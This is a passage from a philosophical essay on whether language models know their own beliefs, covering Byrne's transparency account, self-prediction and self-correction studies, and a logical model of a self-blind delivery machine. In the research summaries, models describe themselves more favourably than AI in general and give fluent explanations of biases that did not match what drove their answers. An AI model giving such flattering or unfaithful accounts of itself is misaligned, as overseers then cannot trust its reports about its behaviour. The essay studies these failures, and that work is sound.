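1. It turns the question into tokens and passes them through its layers. The activations come to reflect what it learned in training about Emi Koussi and the Sahara, as they would if the question were "Is Emi Koussi the highest point in the Sahara?"
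2. From the last activations it computes a high probability for "Yes", again as it would for the plain question.
3. The sampling procedure picks "Yes". The model continues with "I believe it is", because the user asked about belief and people usually answer in the terms of the question.

The model uses its activations throughout but never needs a description of them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel illustrate the difference with computer programs in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. They count Byrne's procedure as an indirect kind of self-knowledge, which is easier to achieve than the ability to inspect hidden states.

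A model could learn this routine from human text. When people in books and online forums are asked "Do you think it will snow?", they reply with things like "Yes, the forecast is terrible", which would also answer "Will it snow?" A model that treats the two questions alike will predict such replies better. Ordinary training could therefore produce the reflex that Conlan and colleagues found extravagant, with little or nothing extra needed.

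Such a model would have learned this way of answering from people, but its answers would depend on its own beliefs rather than merely echo what people say about theirs. If its developers had made it believe that Lyon is the capital of France, it would, like George, deny believing that Paris is.

To test whether a model uses the routine, one could ask it both "Is it true that p?" and "Do you believe that p?" for many statements, including some the model is wrong about. If it uses the routine, the probability of "yes" should be nearly the same for both questions. The test would work best on models that haven't been trained to deny having beliefs, because such training would spoil the comparison.

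### What the routine leaves out

The routine turns "p" into "I believe that p", but someone who has suspended judgement has no "p" to start from. Conlan and colleagues describe the rule Byrne adds for this case: if you are in a poor position to tell whether p, believe that you don't believe that p. For instance, if you are nowhere near New Delhi and haven't seen today's *Times of India*, you conclude that you have no belief about whether it is raining there. Unlike the original rule, this one can give false results, because you may have a firm opinion about the rain without a good source for it. Byrne accepts that we know our lack of opinion less securely than our opinions, but Conlan and colleagues find this implausible.

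A language model has a practical version of the problem, because it always produces a next token. If it gives "yes" a probability of 51 per cent and "no" 49 per cent, it will say "yes" at temperature zero, and the routine will turn this into "I believe so", although the model is almost undecided.

Byrne's rule for degrees of confidence is similar. Under it, you should conclude that you hold a belief with high confidence if it rests on good evidence, and with low confidence if it rests on poor evidence. The rule will mislead anyone whose confidence doesn't match their evidence. The man who trusts his fortune-teller may be certain that he will meet the stranger, but if he sees how poor his evidence is, the rule will lead him to think he is unsure.

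The routine doesn't help with past beliefs. The woman with the umbrella can't learn whether she expected rain yesterday by looking at the sky now. She has to remember, and a language model has to reread its earlier answers, which its users can do as well.

Standing beliefs, the ones people hold even while thinking about something else, raise a different problem. Gertler objects that considering whether p may produce a new belief instead of revealing an old one. Suppose someone asks a man with no opinion about the next election whether he believes the government will lose. He may think it over, decide that it will, and truthfully say he believes it, though he didn't when he heard the question. To find out what he believed before, he would have to rely only on what he already thought and set aside any new evidence, so he would have to be able to tell the two apart.

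Byrne points out that people often don't need to think a question over. You can recall that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and immediately conclude that you believe it. Conlan and colleagues doubt that this covers every case. Suppose a mother is convinced that her son is innocent, although someone caught him stealing. Her conviction doesn't come from an investigation whose details she has forgotten. She can say at once what she believes, but she seems to be consulting that conviction rather than the facts about the theft.

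Gertler's objection applies with some force to language models that reason before they answer. Smolin and Wilder found that separate pieces of reasoning about the same case led to noticeably different estimates. A model that reasons about a question and then adds "I believe so" may be reporting a belief it has only just formed and might not form in the next conversation.

The routine is also hard to extend to other attitudes, such as desires. *Reading One's Own Mind*, which defends an inner-monitor theory, calls the routine clearly inadequate to explain the full range of self-awareness. Gordon thinks he can meet this criticism.

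### Models that predict their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found evidence that language models can predict their own behaviour. They gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asked for the second character of the response it would give if asked to complete it. The model had to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning. They then ran the model on the sentence itself to check the prediction. Other questions were whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money.

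At first the models predicted their own behaviour no better than someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained a second model on the same examples, so both had the same evidence about the first, and tested them on kinds of task that neither had seen in training. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 per cent of the time and Llama predicted it correctly 36.6 per cent.

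In another experiment, they took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these answers were about how GPT-4o would behave. Where its behaviour had changed, it predicted the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of the word it would write next in the mountain sentence might first compute the word, "Fuji", and then report the "u". This would be an ascent routine with one more step, since the model answers a question about itself by doing the task in the question. It would also explain why another model is worse at predicting the answer. When GPT-4o completes the sentence, it gets its own continuation and not Llama's.

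Self-simulation would also explain some of the failures. The models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, presumably because they can't compute a whole review before producing the first word of their answer. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.5 per cent for GPT-4o's predictions about Llama.

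Later studies disagree about how far the advantage extends. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) examines whether models can introspect without being trained to predict themselves. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a response, such as whether a model would still misdescribe a piece of code if someone renamed two of the code's variables. They trained each model on data about itself and on data about the other, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself.

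Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models, including leading ones such as GPT-5.5, how often they would do things like give in to pushback or lie under pressure. They then correlated the answers with the models' measured behaviour, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour slightly better, at 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still, at 0.35. The models seemed to be relying on a general theory of AI assistants, and they described themselves more favourably than AI agents in general.

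*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanation of its own behaviour was more useful for predicting what it would do than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may have come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but models that don't reason in writing also had an advantage.

Self-simulation would explain much of this disagreement. A model can work out one short answer within a single computation, but it can't run through hundreds of conversations to see how often it gives in. If models do answer questions about themselves by self-simulation, "Do you believe that p?" should be among the easiest, because the model only has to answer "Is p true?"

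Even if models are better at modelling themselves than other models, they may not represent their own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models have this advantage but says that the results don't demonstrate explicit awareness of their own processing. Singh and colleagues likewise say that self-simulation would give a model privileged access without representing its first-order states as such.

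### Checking the fact when the question is about the user

If models have learned to answer questions about belief by considering the facts, they might do so even when the belief is someone else's. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen models questions of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The answer is always yes, because the user has just said so. But when the user said she believed that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis and asked whether she believed it, GPT-4o replied that it couldn't be determined.

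On average, the models confirmed the user's belief 92.1 per cent of the time when it was true but only 54.4 per cent of the time when it was false. When the false belief belonged to a third person, as in "Mary believes that p. Does Mary believe that p?", they confirmed it 80.7 per cent of the time. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports a larger version of the study, with 24 models. Those released since May 2024 were still 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, but only 1.6 per cent less likely when the belief was a third person's.

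*Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, a 2026 follow-up, tested nine models with eighteen ways of expressing a belief and found that the weakness was much smaller, or absent, with some wordings. It attributes the errors to models checking whether the claim is true when they should keep track of what the user said. Telling the models not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false claims from 51 to 88 per cent.

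The models may be applying transparency to the wrong person. People who write "Do I believe that?" in an essay or a diary usually go on to consider whether it is true. A model that has learned this pattern may continue it even when "I" refers to the user. It is then following something like the rule about Fred, which gives the correct answer only when the other person is right. People rarely answer "Does Mary believe that?" by considering only the facts, which would explain why the models do better with Mary.

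The errors may instead come from how chatbots are trained. Developers train them to correct users' mistakes, and a chatbot may overdo this when a user mentions that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis. One could test this with models that have had only pre-training. These models should make fewer errors if the cause is a habit of correcting users, but the errors should already be there if the cause is misplaced transparency.

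The first interpretation, if right, weakens the case for self-knowledge. George can tell his own belief about the chemist's closing time from Anna's, but a model that answers a user's questions "Do I believe it?" and "Do you believe it?" by checking whether the claim is true may be right about itself without distinguishing its own beliefs from the user's.

### Is this enough for self-knowledge?

Byrne asked why Shoemaker hadn't just described how George could fake self-knowledge. Fricke explains why Byrne's own account handles this objection better. Shoemaker's reasoning leads George to conclude "I should say that I believe it is raining", which is about what to say, while Byrne's rule leads him to conclude "I believe that it is raining", which is about George himself. The difference between these two beliefs is clear enough in a person, but a language model may output the same sentence in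 either case, and if Gordon is right, it could do so without a full concept of belief.

As with George, whether the model has a second-order belief depends on what it does with its answer. Suppose the user replies that her guidebook names a different mountain as the highest in the Sahara. One model only repeats that it believes Emi Koussi is the highest, and in most conversations it will seem to know what it believes. Another reasons from the fact that it and the guidebook disagree, and suggests looking at a survey map. If it does this consistently, it has a second-order belief by the working definition. It didn't have to observe its own behaviour to form that belief, so it isn't self-blind, even if the belief was easy to form.

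Byrne's critics could accept this description and still deny that the second model knows what it believes. Boyle thinks a reliable habit of moving from "p" to "I believe that p" is not enough, because the model would have nothing it could recognise as a reason for its conclusion. Conlan and colleagues similarly doubt that a true belief can be knowledge if the thinker bases it on something irrelevant. These objections concern whether the model's second-order beliefs are justified. Even if they are not, the model still has true beliefs about its own mind that it can use.

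Byrne thinks that transparency explains why we never meet anyone like George. If people needed a separate faculty for self-knowledge, we would expect some of them to lose it while continuing to reason normally, as people can lose their sight. There seem to be no such cases, so he concludes that the abilities we use to learn about the world are all we need to know our own minds. His argument is about why self-blindness doesn't occur, and doesn't show that it is impossible.

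Byrne defends such a thinker against the charge of irrationality. Gallois had imagined a self-blind creationist who comes to accept the theory of evolution. Since the man never knew that he was a creationist, Gallois argued, he can't remember having believed yesterday that life was six thousand years old. He will instead remember that yesterday life *was* six thousand years old, which contradicts what he now believes. Byrne answers that the new belief has replaced the old one. The man has changed his mind for good reasons without knowing that he changed it.

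## A model that checks its own answer

Shoemaker thought that rational people couldn't manage their beliefs as Gallois's creationist does. In *Self-Intimation and Second-Order Belief*, he gives two reasons for his constitutive account: Moorean sentences are absurd, and awareness of our beliefs helps us keep them in order. If he is right, a language model that finds and corrects a mistake in its own answer would seem to know something about what it believes.

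### Changing your mind without knowing what you believe

Suppose George believes that Anna is at work, and that if she is at work, her car is in the car park. He then sees that the car isn't there. These three statements can't all be true. In his 1988 paper, Shoemaker argues that noticing the inconsistency isn't enough to show George that he has a problem. If he read the same three statements in a novel, he would have no reason to change his mind. He must also be aware that he believes them, or at least that he has some reason to. Otherwise, in a passage that Fricke quotes, he "would have to think, incoherently, that the facts were inconsistent".

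Fricke replies that this confuses what makes something a problem with what you have to know to notice it. A figure is a circle only if all its points are equally far from the centre, but a child can recognise a circle by comparing it with a plate. Similarly, the missing car is a problem for George only because he believes the other two statements, but he can notice it without thinking about his beliefs, just by seeing that there are good reasons to accept each statement and that one of them must be false. He can then wonder whether Anna took the bus.

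Many changes of mind take even less thought. A man who expects to find his key in the drawer opens it, sees that it is empty, and no longer thinks the key is there. A dog hears its food bag rustle, gets nothing, and stops expecting dinner. As Fricke points out, we don't suppose that the dog knew what it believed, or that it concluded that the facts contradicted each other. Young children also revise their beliefs before they can examine their reasons, and *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* argues that a cognitive mechanism explains how they progress from one ability to the other.

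Reflection doesn't always help either. *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, reports his view that some reflective processes act as "cognitive yes-men", making us more confident of what we already believe without making us more reliable.

Shoemaker accepts that some belief revision is automatic. But he thinks people sometimes have to investigate, for example by running an experiment, and need self-knowledge to do so. MIT's handout explains this reply in terms of what would make investigating rational. An automatic process might make George less sure that Anna is at work, but it wouldn't explain why he decides to ring her office. On this view, he rings because he thinks one of his beliefs may be wrong.

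He could also ring because he wants to know where Anna is. Fricke says that we can ask "Is the key really in the drawer?" and go and look, without first describing ourselves as believing that it is. He concedes that scientists rely on knowledge of what they have established, what they suspect and what they are trying to find out. But they keep this knowledge in notes and publications that other people can also read, so a self-blind scientist could get it from her own notebook.

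A different argument gives Shoemaker some support. If George takes it as a fact that Anna is at work, any evidence that she isn't must seem misleading to him, so it is hard to see how he could take it seriously. *Self-knowledge and the Paradox of Belief Revision* suggests that rational people escape this difficulty because they are aware of their beliefs as beliefs. George can tell himself that he only believes Anna is at work. He could usually get the same result by remembering that his source, Anna's rota, is sometimes out of date. This wouldn't help if he had forgotten where he got the idea, so a thinker may sometimes do better by doubting herself.

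Even if every rational person needs self-knowledge, she might get it from an inner sense. In *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, Gertler notes that Armstrong thought purposeful thinking required some way of becoming aware of one's current mental state. His inner scanner would provide it. A critic of his view would have to show that knowledge from a scanner, or from watching one's own behaviour, is the wrong kind of self-knowledge.

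### Burge's juror

The American philosopher Tyler Burge tried to show this in *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (1996). His argument concerns critical reasoning, in which people evaluate their own beliefs and reasons as such and change them accordingly. The dog with the empty bowl reasons, but not critically. In Gertler's reconstruction, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rational people are obliged to meet certain standards, such as fitting their beliefs to their evidence.
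2. To meet some of these standards, they have to reason critically about their own beliefs.
3. They can't do this unless they can know their beliefs non-empirically, meaning in a way that doesn't depend on evidence or on a mechanism that is merely reliable.
4. People can do whatever they are obliged to do.
5. So rational people can know their beliefs non-empirically.

The third step is the controversial one. Burge supports it with the example of a juror who believes that the defendant is guilty and then realises that the evidence is very weak. Ordinarily, this realisation would end the belief, but this juror still has it and must find a way to get rid of it. Sorgiovanni (2019), in *The Agential Point of View*, suggests that the juror might repeatedly imagine the defendant doing what the defendant claims to have been doing at the time. Burge says that this isn't critical reasoning, because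 the juror is treating his belief as something to be managed from outside.

Burge thinks that knowing our own beliefs only by observation would put us all in this position. Suppose Anna is on the jury with George and reasonably concludes that he has no good grounds for thinking the defendant guilty. It doesn't follow that George should change his mind, because Anna may be wrong about what he believes. If George knows his beliefs only as Anna does, he could likewise judge one unsupported without it following that he should give it up. But Burge holds that in critical reasoning, if you reasonably find that a belief of yours is unsupported, you thereby have a reason to give it up.

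Gertler objects that what matters is how the juror's reasons affect the belief, not how she knows about it. For example, she might realise from her impatient tone that she thinks the defendant is guilty, see that she has no good evidence, and immediately stop believing it. Sorgiovanni replies that her conclusion would then affect her belief directly, but the rational connection would still be missing. She might have misread her tone and never held the belief.

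Sorgiovanni admits that people can think carefully about beliefs they discover by observation. If I notice from my behaviour that I believe someone has wronged me, I can ask whether they really did, and this looks like critical reasoning. He replies that Burge is describing a norm that applies only within a single point of view, and that a reviewer who could reasonably be mistaken about the belief under review is in effect a second person.

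This makes sense of Burge's argument but leaves it less useful to constitutive theorists. Sorgiovanni uses constitutive accounts, including Boyle's, to explain how some reasonable judgements about oneself could be guaranteed to be true. Someone who doubts those accounts therefore has little reason to accept the third step. According to *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, Burge thinks that introspective judgements are immune to "brute error", which comes from unlucky circumstances rather than a fault in the thinker. Kate, who believed her therapist, seems to have made this kind of mistake. Burge could say that she wasn't using her normal way of knowing her own mind, but we would then need to know why the normal way can't also fail through no fault of the thinker.

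### "Line 3 is wrong" and "I assumed this without grounds"

Suppose a user tells a language model that her plane lands at Heathrow at 14:10 and asks whether she can catch the 16:30 train from King's Cross. The model drafts this answer:

1. Your plane lands at 14:10.
2. It takes an hour to get out of the airport, so you leave at 15:10.
3. The Tube takes an hour, so you reach King's Cross at 16:00.
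4. You have half an hour to spare.

Developers often have a model criticise such a draft before the user sees it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), for example, uses a separate prompt for this. The prompt tells the model it is a strict critic, shows it the question and a "proposed answer", and instructs it not to assume the answer is right or wrong. It doesn't mention who wrote the answer.

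The model replies that line 3 is wrong, because an hour after 15:10 is 16:10, and changes the last line to twenty minutes. It needs only arithmetic and the text of the draft to do this. It could have corrected a stranger's answer in the same way, and the criticism would be correct even if the model had never believed she would arrive at 16:00.

Suppose the critic also writes, "I assumed without grounds that you were flying in from abroad." The draft doesn't mention where she is coming from, so the critic seems to be reporting a belief behind line 2. One could test this by asking the question again and adding that she is flying from Edinburgh. If the model now allows half an hour for the airport, its first estimate probably rested on that assumption.

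But a stranger might guess the same thing from the draft, since passengers from abroad have to queue for passport control. An experimenter could test for privileged access by adapting Binder and colleagues' method to check whether the model names the assumptions behind its own drafts better than a second model of similar ability that reads the same drafts.

A fluent confession can also be poor evidence that a model knows its own reasoning. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers asked six leading models to identify the answer that a seventeen-year-old had written, then told them which one it was and asked them to explain their reasoning. One model used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations. It acknowledged, for instance, that it had taken enthusiasm for sport as a sign of adolescence. Yet the bias influenced this model the most. It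 already knew that its answer was wrong, so it could have worked out a plausible fault to confess to.

Burge's juror example suggests looking at what the model does next. If it admits that it had no grounds for its assumption but still advises the traveller to have her passport ready, it still holds the belief despite the criticism. If it drops the advice, the criticism seems to have changed the belief. But George would also drop the advice once he noticed that the traveller hadn't said where she was flying from. He can respond to that fact about her message without thinking about his own assumptions.

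### The same mistake under two names

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models trying to correct their reasoning without outside help often changed right answers into wrong ones. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, describe this as a finding about conventional models, which were not trained to reason at length before answering. Huang's finding left open whether those models lacked the knowledge to find their mistakes or had it and failed to use it.

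To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same mistake in two places. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 makes. In one version, Tsui wrote "The answer is 3" into the model's own turn and let the model continue. In the other, the user's message contained the wrong answer. The tests covered 286 very easy questions, 1,313 school-level maths problems and 448 solutions with genuine errors from language models. Tsui then calculated a blind spot for each model:

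blind spot = 1 − (success with the mistake in its own turn / success with the mistake in the user's message)

Success means reaching the right answer despite the mistake. Across 14 open models without reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent. This figure is the relative drop in success when the mistake is the model's own rather than the user's, not the share of its own mistakes that a model misses. For example, a model that succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the mistake was the user's, and 28.4 per cent when it was its own, would have a blind spot of this size.

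The models could have corrected many of the mistakes they left in place. Tsui attributes the failure to fine-tuning, because the texts developers typically use for it rarely show a writer correcting a mistake partway through. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. The effect is clear in the Qwen3 models, which can answer with reasoning on or off. The table gives their average success, in per cent, when the mistake was in their own turn.

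| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, "Wait" added | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7 | 86.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8 | 85.6 | 87.6 |

One word is unlikely to have given these models knowledge of their beliefs. In ordinary text, people who write "Wait" go on to look for a mistake, and the word probably led the models to do the same.

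Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, examined what makes a mistake count as the model's own. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's written reasoning and asked the model to check that reasoning and identify any error. In other versions, they also repeated the claim, character for character, as a message from the user, a result from a calculator or an entry in the system's memory. Each setting had 30 tasks, all ones where the model had failed to correct the error without being asked to check.

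On maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B never pointed out the planted error when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so 86.7 per cent of the time when the error also appeared as a memory. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 53.3 and 93.3 per cent. Repetition alone doesn't explain the difference, because repeating the error within the model's own reasoning barely helped. Encouraging self-doubt didn't help either. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen2.5 72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors, it identified the planted error 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent when simply told to check.

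The models often worked out the right answer anyway, without mentioning the false claim. The new labels made little difference to their final answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but had not learned to single it out and reject it when it was part of their own reasoning.

Burge holds that someone who regards her own belief as she would another person's has lost the connection that makes criticism effective. But these models criticised a claim more readily when it seemed to come from somebody else. Tsui found a matching difference in the activations of two small models, which varied with whether a mistake was in the model's turn or the user's. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for the user's turn made the models correct more of the mistakes in their own turns.

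These results don't show that the models were blind to their own beliefs. A model that gives 2 whenever someone asks for 1 + 1 doesn't believe the answer is 3, even if a researcher has written "3" into its turn. If someone forged a line in George's diary and he didn't notice when he read it, we wouldn't say he was ignorant of what he believed.

Mistakes that a model makes on its own are better candidates for beliefs, and they give a very different result. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models that learned to correct planted errors in training did not learn to correct the ones they tended to make themselves. This is unsurprising if a model checks a claim by considering whether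 it is true, because it will usually accept a claim that it already believes.

### Models that reason before they answer

Models trained to reason at length mostly don't have the blind spot. A version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning succeeded on 91.6 per cent of the school-level problems when the mistake was in its own turn and 88.9 per cent when it was in the user's. DeepSeek-R1 identified the error in every version of Chen and colleagues' test, though they ran only 57 trials. But Qwen3-30B with reasoning on still improved from 53.3 to 83.3 per cent when the claim also appeared as a memory.

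Von Recum and colleagues interrupted the reasoning of nine open models on problems that all nine had already solved, inserting wrong steps, invented facts and irrelevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. The models nearly always recovered, often after phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Paraphrasing a model's earlier reasoning, which removed many of these phrases, made the model less accurate. Reasoning models are also much better at finding the first mistake in a piece of reasoning. On multistep arithmetic, OpenAI's o3 found it 91 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the older GPT-4.

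"Let me check" could equally be read as doubt about one's own belief or as a question about whether the sum is right. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) distinguishes responding to doubt from producing it. In tests of four fairly small models without special reasoning training, expressions of uncertainty that the researchers inserted steered the models away from wrong paths. The models' main weakness was failing to detect errors on their own.

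Models sometimes correct a mistake without criticising it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four open models. In one case, the model's reasoning carried the mistake through to a conclusion of $20, but its final answer was the correct $18. The three DeepSeek-R1 models did this on 55 to 78 per cent of the school-level problems and corrected the mistake openly on fewer than 6 per cent.

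The same thing happened with newly written problems, so the models hadn't simply memorised the answers. It also happened when Phan and colleagues hid the original question, so the models weren't just starting from scratch. The researchers found an activation pattern that accompanied these silent recoveries, and strengthening it made the models better at detecting errors. Such a pattern might represent that a sum is wrong without representing that the model believes the sum.

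Silent recovery was much less common when the mistake was the model's own. By Phan and colleagues' figures, when the smallest R1 model's unaltered reasoning on the school-level problems reached a wrong conclusion, its final answer was right only about 11 per cent of the time. Those problems may have been harder, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result fits Tsui's finding that models are far better at rejecting mistakes they never believed.

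A defender of Shoemaker could say that silent recovery is too automatic to count as rational revision, but that deliberate checking is different. A model that writes a computer program and then designs a test for it seems to be investigating. But its reason for testing can be that the program may return the wrong date, which is a possibility about the program rather than about the model. If the model tests dates with special care because it has often got them wrong, it does use a belief about itself, but it may have got that belief from a log of past errors, as a self-blind scientist would from her notebook.

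So successful self-critique is good evidence that a model can evaluate a text and revise its view of the world, but not that it knows its own attitudes, since George could do all of this too. There would be evidence of self-knowledge if a model could reliably name the unstated assumptions behind its own drafts when other equally able models, given the same drafts and error log, could not.

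## Designing a reasoner that is consistent but does not know what it believes

It is hard to tell whether a language model is self-blind, partly because nobody fully understands what happens inside one. We can avoid this problem by designing a machine on paper, where we choose its parts. If we can describe one that reasons consistently and understands what beliefs are, but can learn its own beliefs only from evidence that outsiders could use, then anyone who agrees with Shoemaker has to explain why it isn't rational.

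### A delivery machine that can't look into its own memory

Suppose engineers build a machine, Unit 7, to deliver parcels in a small town. It has a store of sentences such as "It is raining" and "The chemist closes at six". An inference engine adds what follows from these sentences and, when two of them conflict, removes the one with less support. A planner uses the store to decide what to do, so when "It is raining" is in the store, the machine puts a waterproof cover over the parcels.

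The store and the engine date back at least to Kurt Konolige's "deduction model" of belief, described in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, Croft and colleagues, 1985), in which a robot has an initial set of beliefs and a process that derives some, but not necessarily all, of their consequences. (Moore here is the computer scientist Robert Moore, not the philosopher G. E. Moore.) Unit 7 meets the working definition of first-order belief, because a single stored sentence accounts for what it says about the rain, which roads it takes and whether it covers the parcels.

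The engineers then give the machine the concept of belief by giving it general knowledge about people. People mostly believe what they see and what reliable sources tell them. They act on their beliefs, usually say what they believe, and are sometimes wrong. So when Anna sets off for the chemist at half past six, the machine stores "Anna believes that the chemist is still open" and rings to tell her that it closed at six.

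They leave out any part of the program that would turn "It is raining" into "Unit 7 believes that it is raining". The machine keeps a log of where it has been and what it has done and said, and it can apply its knowledge of believers to Unit 7 as it does to Anna. If the log shows Unit 7 covering the parcels, the machine can conclude that Unit 7 believes it is raining, as could anyone else who read the log.

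### Three principles about belief

Logicians write Bp for "the agent believes that p", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and → for "if … then". Three principles matter here:

1. Closure: B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq). If the machine believes that the roads are slippery if it is raining, and believes that it is raining, then it believes that the roads are slippery.
2. Consistency: Bp → ¬B¬p. If it believes that it is raining, it doesn't also believe that it isn't.
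3. Positive introspection: Bp → BBp. If it believes that it is raining, it believes that it believes this.

The third principle is Barnett's second rule written in symbols. Jaakko Hintikka included it in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which did much to found this branch of logic. *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic* (Rieger 2015) starts with only closure, consistency and the assumption that the agent believes every logical truth.

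No real machine could draw every conclusion that follows from its beliefs. The idealisation is still useful, because if even a perfect logician can be ignorant of its own beliefs, the ignorance doesn't come from a failure to draw conclusions.

### A consistent machine that is wrong about itself

One case where the first two principles hold and the third fails is enough to prove that the third doesn't follow from them. Logicians build such cases from "worlds", which are complete ways things might be, including what the agent believes. One world is "accessible" from another if it fits everything the agent believes in that other world. The agent believes something in a world if it is true in every world accessible from that one.

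Closure then holds, because if "p → q" and "p" are both true in every world accessible from the agent's world, so is "q". Consistency holds as long as each world has at least one world accessible from it, because "p" and "¬p" can't both be true in the same world.

Suppose it is raining and Unit 7's sensor has detected the rain, but the motor that moves the cover has jammed. The log shows Unit 7 driving with its parcels exposed. The machine concludes that it is raining but that Unit 7 believes it is dry. Three worlds are enough to represent this, with p standing for "it is raining".

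| World | Is it raining? | Which world does it see? | Does the machine believe it is raining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | 2 | No |
| 2 | No | 2 | No |

World 0 is the actual world. The only world accessible from world 0 is world 1, where it is raining, so the machine believes that it is raining. The only world accessible from world 1 is world 2, where it is dry, so in world 1 the machine doesn't believe that it is raining. Both halves of "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is" are therefore true in world 1. Since world 1 is the only world accessible from world 0, the machine in world 0 believes the whole Moorean sentence.

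Positive introspection fails in world 0, because the machine believes that it is raining but doesn't believe that it believes this. Closure and consistency hold in all three worlds, including world 0, so they don't imply positive introspection. Rieger uses a model of this kind to show that closure and consistency don't rule out Moorean beliefs.

A small change turns the machine's error into ignorance. We add a world 3, where it is raining and which sees only itself, and let world 0 see both world 1 and world 3. It is raining in both, so in world 0 the machine still believes that it is raining. But it has this belief in world 3 and not in world 1, so in world 0 it has no view about whether it has the belief, as we would expect if the log were blank.

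Even so, this ideal machine has some second-order beliefs. It believes every logical truth, such as that it is either raining or not raining, and the rule that gives it this belief also makes it believe that it holds the belief. But an outsider who had read the machine's specification would also know that the machine holds it, so the machine can still be self-blind.

### Which principle rules out the mistake?

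Adding positive introspection makes the Moorean belief impossible:

1. Suppose the machine believes p ∧ ¬Bp.
2. By closure, it believes p, and it also believes ¬Bp.
3. Since it believes p, positive introspection implies that it believes Bp.
4. It now believes both Bp and ¬Bp, which consistency forbids.

Positive introspection, the principle that anyone who believes something also believes that they believe it, was the core of Hintikka's explanation of Moore's paradox. Páez (2020), in *Moore's Paradox and the logic of belief*, thinks the explanation is right but the principle is too strong. If it were a law of logic, "Mary believes that it is raining but she does not believe that she believes it" would be a contradiction, and that sentence plainly isn't one.

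Páez traces the mistake to Hintikka's account of when a situation is compatible with a person's beliefs. On that account, a situation is compatible with what Mary believes only if she still holds those beliefs in it. But all her beliefs about the weather can be true in a situation where she slept through the rain and formed none of them.

Páez proposes a weaker principle, which amounts to

Bp → ¬B¬Bp.

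Barnett's third rule is that if you believe something, you don't believe that you don't believe it. This is enough to block the Moorean belief. Rieger reached the same principle by a different route and proved that nothing weaker would work, given closure and consistency. The principle also excludes every other belief that could be true but can't be true of someone who holds it.

The model with world 3 satisfies the weaker principle, so a machine that obeys this principle can be ignorant of its beliefs but not wrong about them. Rieger defends the principle as a way to avoid false beliefs, without appealing to introspection. He thinks being bad at introspection is more like having poor eyesight than believing a contradiction.

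But it would be hard to build the weaker principle into Unit 7 without giving it some access to its store. When the log contains evidence that Unit 7 doesn't believe it is raining, part of the program has to check whether "It is raining" is in the store and, if so, block the false conclusion. This check needn't add anything to the store, but if Unit 7 could detect the block, it could infer that it does believe it is raining. So a mechanism for avoiding errors about oneself can easily become a source of self-knowledge.

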